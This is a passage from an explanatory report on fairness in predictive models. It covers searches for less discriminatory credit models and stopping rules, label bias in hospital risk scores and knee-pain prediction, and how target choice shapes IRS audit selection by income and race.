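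A certificate that no better alternative exists applies only to one sample and one type of model. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* addresses the sampling problem with a statistical test. The test assumes that no better alternative exists and rejects that hypothesis only if the data clearly contradict it. A company that passes has not proved that there is no better alternative, since a small dataset may not contain enough evidence to reveal one.

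### Alternatives to a criminal-risk score

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) searches among all models whose performance is close to the baseline's. It sets a maximum error and minimises the gap between groups, rather than minimising error under a limit on unfairness. This suits a lender that knows how much performance it can give up but has no figure for an acceptable gap.

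They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. COMPAS uses up to 137 features. The alternatives used only age and the number of prior offences, taken from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The table gives the average predicted risk of Black defendants minus that of white defendants, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | COMPAS | Smallest among alternatives | Largest among alternatives |
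|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 0.194 | −0.060 | 0.120 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.156 | 0.049 | 0.125 |
| Those who did not | 0.174 | 0.044 | 0.117 |

Coston and colleagues allowed alternative models a training loss within 1% of COMPAS's. If COMPAS had a loss of 0.200, an alternative could have up to 0.202, which is different from losing one percentage point of accuracy. Among defendants who reoffended, the disparity fell from 0.156 to 0.049, a drop of almost 11 points on a 100-point scale, or 69%. Among those who did not, it fell by 13 points, or 75%.

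Part of this improvement must come from using a different design with far fewer features, rather than from choosing well among similar models, because even the most unequal alternative had a smaller disparity than COMPAS on every measure. The range among the alternatives is a better guide to multiplicity, and it is still wide, since the smallest disparity among defendants who reoffended is less than half the largest. No alternative eliminated the disparity within that group or among those who did not reoffend, so eliminating it would probably reduce accuracy further. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

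To meet the error limit, the method may combine two models and choose between them at random for each decision. Gillis and colleagues object that a lender could not use such a system, because a refused applicant could keep applying until approved. An auditor can still use the result to show how small a gap is possible.

Coston and colleagues also studied 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, comparing applicants from disadvantaged regions with everyone else. The bank had funded only 45% of the applications, so they used the outcomes of funded applicants with similar records to estimate whether the others would have repaid. This works only if funded applicants were no more likely to repay than unfunded applicants with the same records. That assumption could be false if bank staff acted on information that wasn't recorded.

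To check the results, they simulated funding decisions and defaults for every applicant. Using the estimated outcomes, they found models with smaller disparities and a similar AUC. When they tested the models only on funded applicants, every method appeared fairer than it was. A lender that measures fairness only among its own borrowers may therefore underestimate the gap among all applicants.

### When a lender can stop retraining

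A lender can always train one more model, so it needs some way to show that it has searched enough. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, by Hays and three colleagues, all of them authors of the papers on limits, quotes a financial-services blog's complaint that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule, which works as follows:

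1. The lender decides what a smaller gap is worth and what training a model costs. Dividing the cost by the value gives γ, the smallest expected improvement worth paying for.
2. It fixes a random training procedure and a minimum accuracy, and discards any model below that minimum.
3. It trains a model, measures its selection-rate gap on held-out data, and keeps the model with the smallest gap so far.
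4. It calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next model will have a smaller gap still.
5. It multiplies this chance by the smallest gap so far, which is the most that any new model could remove.
6. It stops if the product is below γ, and otherwise trains another model.

The limit in step 4 depends only on the number of models trained, t, and on the accepted risk of error, δ. From the second model onwards it is

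p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

With δ at 5%, p is 44% after 10 models, 11% after 60 and 1% after 1,000. If 61 models come in random order, the last one has a 1 in 61 (1.6%) chance of being the best. The rule uses 11% because the first 60 may have been unusually poor, and because the lender can check its results after every model and stop at any point. In the loan example, if the best gap stays at 18 points and the bank wants an expected improvement of at least one point per model, it would stop after about 140 models.

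The rule guarantees with 95% probability that, when the lender stops, training one more model isn't worth its cost on average. This guarantee assumes that, as the search continues, the best model's measured gap understates its true gap by at least as much as before. Hays and colleagues tested this assumption with a fixed pool of trained models whose true gaps they knew. With ordinary training methods, the calculated limit was too low at some point in up to 8% of searches on income data and 16–38% on employment data, but never on mortgage data. They attribute these failures to the artificial pool and expect the assumption to hold in real searches. That is plausible, but a lender that shows such a certificate to a court should be ready to defend the assumption.

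### What retraining gained

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on census income data, Alabama employment data and New York mortgage decisions. For each dataset, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models of each type on each sample, with a new random split of the data every time. The table shows the average gap in selection rate between white people and everyone else, in percentage points, with the standard deviation in brackets.

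| Model type | Income | Employment | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.8 (1.0) | 7.3 (1.5) | 30.0 (2.1) |
| Random forest | 6.0 (1.3) | 3.2 (1.4) | 19.2 (5.2) |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 10.9 (1.3) | 6.3 (1.3) | 19.4 (1.3) |

Hays and colleagues plot the gains from searching but don't list them, so these figures are rough estimates from the table. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the fairest of 60 models should have a gap about 2.3 standard deviations below the average. That would be a reduction of two to three points on the income data, about three on employment, and three to twelve on mortgages, depending on the type of model. A real search would gain less, because the lender picks by measured gaps and not true ones. The standard deviations also include differences between the 45 samples, and a lender has only one sample.

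The loss of accuracy was mostly small. The gaps of the fairest and least fair models often differed by about 20 points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. The main exception was random forests on mortgage data, where choosing the fairest model could lower accuracy by about 5%. The estimated gain is also largest there, so a lender should not count on getting all twelve points without losing accuracy.

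Most of the benefit came early. For every dataset and model type, after about 60 models, each further one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. In several cases the gains were already tiny after fewer than ten. But Hays and colleagues could calculate this only because they knew the whole pool. A lender that relies on the rule has to train more models to be sure that further gains would be small. If its smallest gap so far is 10 points, the formula requires more than 2,000 models to certify that the next one would reduce the gap by less than 0.05 points. At the experiment's estimated cost of $0.00004 per model, they would cost about eight cents, but a large commercial credit model costs far more to train.

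In an earlier experiment, Laufer and colleagues drew 100 models at a time from a pool of 10,000, picked the one with the smallest gap on one dataset, and tested it on data from other people. Compared with the average model, the gap on income data fell by 4.5 points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and at most 1.0 for random forests. Usefulness to the company fell significantly only for logistic regression, and rose slightly for random forests. On the much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant reduction.

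The chosen model was often not the fairest of the 100 on the new data. It was the fairest in 73% of searches with decision trees, but in only 30–37% with random forests and less than 2% on the German data, which is little better than picking at random. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should be wary of punishing a company for having tested and rejected a model that later proves fairer, because this will often happen in an honest search.

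Retraining may achieve less at a real lender than in these experiments. Credit companies often have hundreds of thousands or millions of records, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to differ less from one another. Changing the type of model sometimes narrowed the gap more than retraining did. On the mortgage data, gradient-boosted trees had an average gap almost 11 points smaller than logistic regression and were also more accurate (78% against 73%). Retraining logistic regression 60 times would narrow the gap by about five points at best, by the same rough estimate.

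The stopping rule shows only that repeating the same training procedure is no longer worthwhile. Hays et al. suggest that a lender at that point should work on other parts of the pipeline. Laufer et al. and Gillis et al. kept the data and the target fixed, and both groups acknowledge that changing either one might produce a fairer alternative.

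## Changing the label in health care: from costs to illness, from X-ray grades to pain

The searches for fairer credit models varied the features, the settings and the random seed, but kept the same target. Two medical studies changed the target. A label is the target's recorded value for a past case, such as the amount a patient cost last year. Labels are biased when they reflect what the user wants to know less accurately for one group than for another. A model trained on biased labels learns their errors, and the usual tests don't reveal this because they compare the model's predictions with the same labels.

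### A score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use a commercial risk score to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, without naming the score's developer.

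The score predicts a patient's total medical cost in the following year from one year of insurance claims, using age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked patients' own doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They could compare each score with the patient's bills, diagnoses and laboratory results in the year it was meant to predict. The score was nearly unbiased as a predictor of cost. Among patients with the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.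 They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score, so the finding does not depend on counting diagnoses.

Both results can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, distrust of the medical system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore understate how ill Black patients are.

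### Who would get a place under another label

To measure the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it who had more chronic conditions. They repeated the swap until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

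No hospital could expect that result from a better model, because the swaps relied on the conditions patients turned out to have during the year, which nobody knows when the programme chooses its patients.

In a separate experiment to see what retraining could achieve, the researchers trained three models in the same way, without race as an input, on two thirds of the data. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest in the remaining third of the data.

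| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Whether changing the label reduces accuracy depends on which patients the hospital wants to find. If it wants to find the most expensive patients, switching from total cost to chronic conditions lowers the share of costs captured by 4.4 percentage points, a loss of more than a quarter. Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' performance notably similar, which understates the difference on this measure. If the hospital wants to find the sickest patients, the same switch gains 4.3 percentage points, an improvement of about two fifths.

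Avoidable cost is probably the best measure of what these programmes can save, since they work mainly by preventing emergencies and increase spending on primary care. The model trained on avoidable cost predicts it better than the model trained on total cost does, and the share of Black patients among those it selects is 1.5 times as large. A hospital that cared only about preventable spending could therefore have chosen a model that was both fairer and more accurate.

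The selection-rate gap, which US regulators use in lending, would be misleading here. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so the total-cost model selected roughly 3.6% of Black patients and 2.9% of white patients, while the chronic-conditions model selected 6.7% and 2.5%. The gap in favour of Black patients grew from less than one percentage point to more than four. But Black patients were also sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for white patients, so equal selection rates would have left more of their needs unmet. The number of places is fixed, so some white patients would lose theirs to patients with greater predicted need.

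Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which is not significantly different (P = 0.83). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9%.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the score's developer, which repeated it on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the developer then replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the data, features and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This figure measures the difference in illness at equal scores, so it is not comparable with the shares of patients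 selected. The article does not report how well the new version predicted cost, and it describes a public release as a goal.

### Predicting pain from knee X-rays

In 2021, Emma Pierson and four co-authors, including Obermeyer, changed the label for a different kind of data, knee X-rays. Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may miss damage inside the knee. Surgery can help only in the second case.

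The team trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone, to see whether the image contains information about pain that the grade leaves out. The data came from 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, with 36,369 observations, one for each knee at each visit. The team trained the network on 2,877 of these people and tested it on the other 1,295. As a secondary task during training, the network also predicted the radiologists' grade and 18 other features of the X-ray, which steered it towards medically meaningful patterns.

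| | Radiologist's grade | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in pain explained | 10% | 16% |
| Racial gap in pain explained | 9% | 43% |
| Income gap in pain explained | 16% | 32% |
| Education gap in pain explained | 8% | 30% |

On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The difference was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade and 6.1 among those with the same network score. The network score therefore accounted for 43% of the gap (95% interval 33% to 56%), and even the low end of that range is far above the grade's 9%. Both measures predict an individual's pain poorly, but the new label improved accuracy and explained more of the racial gap, so there was no trade-off between the two.

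The network's score still predicted pain after the team adjusted for race, income and education, and it did so better than the grade within every group they examined. This suggests that the network had not simply learned to recognise a patient's race from the image and predict more pain for Black patients. Stronger evidence comes from a network trained without any Black patients. It could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but mixed samples explained 4.9 times as much on average, so part of the benefit came from the variety of patients and not from the label alone.

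The team also simulated a rule for knee replacement, under which a knee qualifies if the patient has severe pain and the X-ray shows severe disease. When they replaced the X-ray grade with the network's score, keeping the number of knees classed as severely diseased the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The simulation is speculative, because the team did not observe surgeons' decisions and formal guidelines require only some evidence of damage on the X-ray. Nobody yet knows whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery, or which features of the knee the network uses.

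A shortage of suitable data may slow this approach. According to slides on the study published by the National Academies, every hospital stores X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays linked to patients' reports of pain are much harder to find.

### Why accuracy on a biased label misleads

As a check on their method, Pierson's team also trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grade. It explained 87% of the variation in grades, whereas the main network explained only 16% of the variation in pain. This difference shows only that grades are easier to predict than pain. A developer who used it to choose between the networks would pick the one that predicts grades, which would miss whatever the grades miss even if its predictions were perfect.

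The hospital data show how a biased label can create the appearance of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. A developer with only billing records would see that the model trained on illness captures 12.1% of costs and the one trained on cost captures 16.5%, and would conclude that the fairer model is less accurate. With records of illness, the developer would find that the fairer model is more accurate.

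Fairness tests can mislead in the same way. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) used the synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained a model to predict cost without using race. At the 55th percentile of its scores, white patients cost more than Black patients, which looks like bias against white patients. Adding race as a feature removed this difference in cost but widened the difference in illness, because the new model correctly predicted lower spending on Black patients and so ranked them lower. A developer who tested only against cost would have thought the model had become fairer.

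Mhasawade and colleagues also work out when a substitute label can reveal unfairness in the true outcome. Suppose the true outcome affects the label, and patients with the same true outcome have the same chance of each label regardless of group. If the label then differs between groups with equal scores, the true outcome must differ too. Finding no difference in the label is weaker evidence, because noise in the label can hide a difference in the true outcome. The approach needs at least one unbiased label, and we cannot tell from the data alone which label that is. In the hospital example, they assume it is the count of chronic conditions.

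### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model every available feature, reasoning that useful information helps and training will filter out the rest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this reasoning can fail when the label is biased.

Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, X the features already in the model and Z a new feature. Assume that both models predict Y′ as well as their features allow. Adding Z changes the average squared error on the true outcome by

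reduction in squared error on Y′ − 2 × average covariance of the new prediction with Y, given X

A positive result means that adding the feature made the model worse at predicting Y. The first term is never negative, so the more a feature helps to predict the label, the more it must also help to predict the true outcome to keep the result from being positive. If the new prediction tends to rise as the true outcome falls among people who are alike on X, adding the feature makes the model worse. In a model that is linear in Z, this happens when Z is related to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other.

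Their main example is arrests, which are often used as a substitute for offending. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. But the heavier policing also makes that person more likely to be arrested again, so a model that predicts arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise a score that it should lower.

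In the equations behind this example, when the neighbourhood has no effect on offending, adding it to the model reduces the typical error in predicting arrests from 0.97 to 0.91 but increases the error in predicting offending from 0.99 to 1.07. Giving everyone the same average score produces an error of 1 on this scale. The extra feature therefore makes the model worse than that constant score at its real purpose, predicting offending, although every test against arrests would show an improvement.

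Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same pattern in the artificial hospital data. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 features, and another to predict it from only the 128 that describe current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. They counted patients with at least three chronic conditions the following year as high-need. The smaller model selected more high-need patients and more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. A hospital that cannot get a better label may therefore still improve its score by removing features.

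This does not justify the "drop-one" searches common in lending, because a record of default is much closer to what a lender wants to know than a medical bill is to illness. Deciding which features to delete also requires some knowledge of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring that outcome for a small group of people, which may be large enough to compare sets of features even if it is too small to train a model.

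### Is the better label right?

Illness is arguably no more neutral a target than cost. A count of chronic conditions gives high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. The sickest patients are also not necessarily those a programme can help most, although health systems generally assume they are.

The objection is a reason to choose the label carefully, but not a reason to keep using cost, because cost also weights illnesses by what insurers happened to pay for them. Combining several targets still requires a judgement about how much each one matters. For example, a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, ranks homeless people for housing by adding up their predicted chances of a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking and at least four emergency visits. Giving the three predictions equal weight is a decision about whose need matters most. Jail bookings also depend partly on where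 police patrol.

Unequal recording is a more serious problem. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients in the hospital study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9). If doctors missed more of Black patients' illnesses, the true difference in health was larger than the study found. Diagnoses would then be a better label than cost, but a model trained on them would still understate Black patients' needs. Laboratory results avoid some of the problem, but only for patients who had the tests.

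Reports of pain may also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the knee. The network is partly protected against this because its only input is the X-ray, so these differences can affect its score only if the image contains information about the patient's group.

Labels also change when a programme works. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, re-examined the hospital data, treating high cost as a sign of high need. Among patients outside the programme, the cost label wrongly marked 37% of those without high need as having it, and missed 39% of those who did have it. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%, probably because closer supervision leads to more bills. An illness label could err in the other direction, because if the programme prevents a flare-up, the patient will appear in the records not to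 have needed help.

Guerdan and colleagues propose correcting the old label instead of replacing it. Their method estimates how often the label is wrong for patients with and without the treatment, then adjusts the training loss to match, on average, the loss the true outcome would give. It also gives more weight to the kinds of patients who rarely received the treatment. But the basic version assumes that, for a given need and treatment, the label is equally unreliable for everyone. The cost label violates this assumption because it understates need more for Black patients. A developer would therefore have to estimate separate error rates by race, which requires better data on need or strong assumptions about it.

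### What deployed scores predict in 2026

Some health systems now use scores that predict something other than total cost. In Maryland, the Hilltop Institute's *Hilltop Prediction Models Specifications and Codebook* (revised March 2026) describes a model that predicts avoidable hospital events, defined using a federal list of admissions that good outpatient care can often prevent. This target resembles the avoidable-cost label in the 2019 experiment. Because it counts events instead of dollars, a patient does not rank lower just because the hospital spent less on the stay. It can still miss people who needed hospital care and did not get it.

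The Hilltop Institute's predictive model gives patients a new score every month, and the institute's researchers have assessed it for bias by race and sex, according to *Hilltop researchers publish study on predictive model bias*. Any such assessment that relies on recorded hospital events will have the same gaps as those records.

Cost is still a natural target when a model is used to set payments. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, pays private health plans more for members who are likely to cost more. *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025) describes a study in *JAMA Health Forum* which found that changes to the payment formulas could reduce racial and ethnic disparities without disrupting the system as a whole. Deciding which patients need a nurse is a different purpose, so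 a hospital that uses a payment score for it should first check the score against illness.

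## Tax audits: predicting how much is owed instead of who misreports

The hospital score misled because it predicted cost instead of illness. A target can also mislead by recording whether something happened but not how much. Since the 1970s, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, has used models to help choose which tax returns to audit. These models have traditionally estimated how likely a taxpayer is to have understated the tax they owe, so a return that is almost certainly wrong by $300 can rank above one that may be wrong by $30,000.

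In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) simulated what would happen if the IRS predicted how much tax was owed instead of who misreported. They worked with the IRS and the Treasury Department, which gave them anonymised records of 71,900 randomly chosen audits from 2010 to 2014.

### Who gets audited, and who misreports

Americans calculate their own income tax, and each year they pay about $440 billion less than they owe. The IRS looks for the missing money by auditing a small share of returns, either by letter or in person. That share fell from 1% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2016. It fell furthest for people earning $1–5 million, from about 8% to 2.2%, partly because the agency lost more of its in-person examiners than of those who work by mail.

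In the years after 2010, people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 were audited at a higher rate than people in any higher tenth of the income distribution. Yet the share of people who understate their tax by more than $200 rises fairly steadily with income, and the average amount understated is largest in the top tenth.

Most fairness measures test whether a model treats similar people alike. Black, Elzayn and colleagues studied vertical equity, which means treating people in different circumstances appropriately differently. Their benchmark was an "oracle", a hypothetical selector that is given every taxpayer's true misreporting and audits the largest amounts first. Its audit rate generally rises with income. They also considered a simpler standard, monotonicity, under which the audit rate must never fall as income rises. Neither standard fully defines fairness, which also depends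 on how much an audit burdens people at each income and how far it deters others from cheating.

Ordinary audits reveal only what was wrong with returns that already looked suspicious, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The IRS's random audits include returns that nobody would have picked, and examiners go through each one almost line by line. Researchers can weight the results to represent all taxpayers and then estimate what any selection rule would have found. However, even these audits miss some evasion at the top of the income distribution, so they probably understate the case for auditing high earners.

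### What each model would have found

Black, Elzayn and colleagues trained their models on three quarters of the random audits and tested them on the rest. Each model ranked the returns, and the simulated agency audited the top 0.644%, or about 1.1 million returns a year, which matches the average audit rate in those years. They report the annual results below, counting an audit as fruitless unless the taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200.

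| Model | Tax found | Fruitless audits | Audit cost | Overlap with oracle's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicts whether a return is wrong** | | | | |
| Older linear model | $6.07bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn | 9% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | $4.05bn | 4.2% | $0.08bn | 0% |
| Random forest | $3.05bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn | 0% |
| Random forest, equal audit rates | $2.75bn | 8.0% | $0.07bn | 8% |
| Random forest, equal true-positive rates | $0.69bn | 12.4% | $0.15bn | 4% |
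| Random forest, equalised odds | $0.53bn | 13.6% | $0.15bn | 4% |
| Random forest, monotonicity rule | $3.00bn | 4.0% | $0.10bn | 1% |
| **Predicts the amount** | | | | |
| Random forest | $10.22bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn | 23% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | $10.20bn | 20.0% | $0.50bn | 22% |
| **Oracle** | $29.40bn | 0% | $0.33bn | 100% |

The linear model approximates the method the IRS has historically used. The model's audit rate rises roughly with income, so the concentration of real audits on poorer people may come from other parts of the selection process. Replacing the linear model with a random forest, a more flexible model, cut fruitless audits from 12.8% to 3.5% but also halved the tax found. The random forest selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody in the top fifth.

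A better classifier can make audits less fair because it ranks returns by how likely they are to be wrong, and misreporting by high earners seems to be harder to predict. Suppose one taxpayer has a 95% chance of owing an extra $400 and another has a 40% chance of owing an extra $20,000. The classifier ranks the first taxpayer higher, but a regression model that predicts the extra amount owed ranks the second higher, because it predicts about $380 for the first and $8,000 for the second.

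Switching the random forest from classification to regression more than tripled the tax found. The regression forest also found two thirds more tax than the older linear model. It moved audits towards high incomes, in a pattern close to the oracle's, without a fairness constraint.

However, the change raised the share of fruitless audits from 3.5% to 23.3%, so about 220,000 more people a year would go through an audit that found no unpaid tax. The average audit would cost the agency about $440 instead of $70. The change would improve both fairness and performance for an agency that wants to recover unpaid tax, but it would greatly reduce accuracy for one that mainly wants to avoid auditing honest taxpayers.

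The exact amounts are uncertain. The test set has about 18,000 returns, so 0.644% is only about 120 returns before any weighting. The table has no margins of error, so small differences between models mean little, although a threefold difference is harder to attribute to chance.

Raising the classifier's $200 threshold to $5,000 made the random forest concentrate its audits even more on lower incomes. At $10,000, the audits shifted almost entirely to high incomes and found $10.1 billion, but the reported share of fruitless audits reached 64.1%. That figure may count every misreport below $10,000 as fruitless. Even with the higher threshold, the classifier still treats an $11,000 misreport the same as a $500,000 one.

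### Why the fairness constraints failed

The researchers also tried in-processing, training random forests under fairness constraints with people grouped into tenths by income. The strictest constraint, equalised odds, requires the chance of an audit to be the same across income groups among people who misreport, and also among people who don't.

There was a reason to expect this to help. Take two income groups of equal size, with m₁ and m₂ people who misreport. If the agency audits a share β of misreporters and a share α of everyone else in both groups, the numbers of audits differ by

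A₂ − A₁ = (β − α) × (m₂ − m₁)

As long as misreporters are more likely than others to face an audit, the group with more misreporting gets more audits. Misreporting rises with income, so audits should too.

The constraint equalised predictions across income groups, but not audits. The model trained for equal selection flagged between 35% and 37% of people in every income group in the training data. But the agency can audit only about one in 55 of the people flagged, those with the highest scores, and the training method requires equality only across all predictions, not within that smaller group. With the model trained for equal true-positive rates, the share of misreporters who were audited ranged from 0.9% in one income group to 3.4% in another.

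Enforcing equalised odds also cut the tax found by more than 80%. The constrained models were trained on only 100,000 records because the method is slow, but an unconstrained random forest trained on the same number still found $3.19 billion, so the smaller sample does not explain the loss. The constraint probably disturbed the order of the highest scores, which is all that matters when the agency can audit so few returns. It also left the target unchanged, so the model was still not trained to rank large misreports above small ones.

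Adjusting the finished model's cut-offs for each income group did little better. For two of the three fairness definitions, it left the audit rates unchanged, because these adjustments mostly affect borderline cases and the agency audits only the taxpayers with the most confident predictions.

The monotonicity rule applies when returns are selected for audit. It picks those with the highest predicted chance of misreporting, provided that no income group has a lower audit rate than the group below it. This reduced the tax found by only $50 million, or less than 2%. But it only just met the standard, by auditing every group from the fourth income decile up at the same rate. A developer who looked only at the small loss might keep the rule and never discover that predicting the amount owed finds more than three times as much tax.

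### How a tight budget undoes the gain

The simulations so far fix the number of audits and ignore what each one costs. Black, Elzayn and colleagues also simulated a fixed budget of $125 million a year, their estimate of what the agency spent on examiners' time. To find the most tax within that budget, the agency should start with the returns that have the highest ratio of predicted value to audit cost. An audit in the top income group can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, so this rule selected low-income taxpayers almost exclusively, even with the regression model's predictions.

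Suppose an audit by mail costs $23 and should find $1,000, while one in person costs $370 and should find $10,000. The mail audit returns $43 per dollar spent and the in-person audit $27. For $370, the agency could do 16 mail audits and expect to find $16,000, but it would be auditing 16 poorer households instead of one richer one.

Under this budget, fairness and revenue conflict. With the regression model's predictions, the agency would find $21.1 billion if it ranked returns by value per dollar of cost, but only $2.2 billion if it ranked them by predicted amount, because expensive audits would soon use up the budget. A classifier ranked by probability alone would find $3.7 billion. The fairer model therefore needs a larger budget. The $0.50 billion in the table is four times what the researchers estimate the agency spent.

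The costs partly reflect the agency's own choices. It audits poorer people mostly by mail and treats a missing reply as an admission, so these audits take examiners little time. One study that Black, Elzayn and colleagues cite found that up to 75% of mail audits of one tax credit ended against the taxpayer because no reply came, the mail couldn't be delivered or the evidence was insufficient.

Research on actual audit spending also casts doubt on the idea that auditing poorer taxpayers brings the best return. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) uses the agency's detailed accounts to estimate that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for the poorer half. The simulation counts only examiners' time as a cost and assumes the agency can find as many of the most profitable low-cost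 audits as it wants. An agency that ranks audits by return per dollar could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on what it counts as costs and returns.

### Estimating audit rates by race

Three members of the same team also worked on *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2023), the work became possible after a presidential order required federal agencies to assess how their programmes affect racial equity.

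The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. The probabilistic estimate counts each taxpayer partly in each group, in proportion to that probability, as in the tests of Upstart's model. The linear estimate fits a straight line relating audits to the probability and takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%.

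Each method has an error that the researchers could describe exactly. Let Y be 1 for an audited taxpayer, B be 1 for a Black taxpayer, and b be the estimated probability:

probabilistic estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

linear estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if Black people face more audits than others with the same estimated probability. Splitting each person between the groups then hides part of the gap. The second covariance is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits, perhaps because they live in poorer neighbourhoods. The line's estimate of the racial gap then includes some of the effect of poverty. If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

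To check this, Elzayn and colleagues matched tax records to voter registrations in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both covariances were positive. The estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. At the low end, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. At the high end, it audited 1.71% and 0.36%, a gap of 1.34 points. When the researchers used stated race instead of estimates, the gap in North Carolina was 0.84 points, or 1.28 after they weighted the sample to resemble the whole country. Other years between 2010 and 2018 gave similar results.

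Most of the gap came from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which low- and middle-income workers can receive even if they owe no tax. Black taxpayers claim it more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than other people, but that explained only about a fifth of the gap in the researchers' main breakdown. Over two thirds came from the IRS auditing Black claimants more often than other claimants. By the lower estimate, it audited 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others, and this difference remained when the researchers compared people who had understated their tax by similar amounts.

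### Credits or all underreported tax

Computers choose most EITC audits without information about race, so the researchers looked for the cause of the racial disparity in what the agency was trying to find. Its main programme for selecting these audits looks for people who claim refundable credits, such as the EITC, that they aren't entitled to. It gives less weight to other errors, such as hidden income.

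The researchers trained two random forests on random audits of EITC claimants. One predicted the amount of overclaimed credits, and the other predicted the total tax underreported from any source. Both selected 1.45% of claimants, the actual audit rate in 2014.

| | Predicts overclaimed credits | Predicts all underreported tax |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate, Black claimants | 2.84% | 0.45% |
| Audit rate, other claimants | 1.09% | 1.71% |
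| Underreported tax found per year | $2.30bn | $4.11bn |
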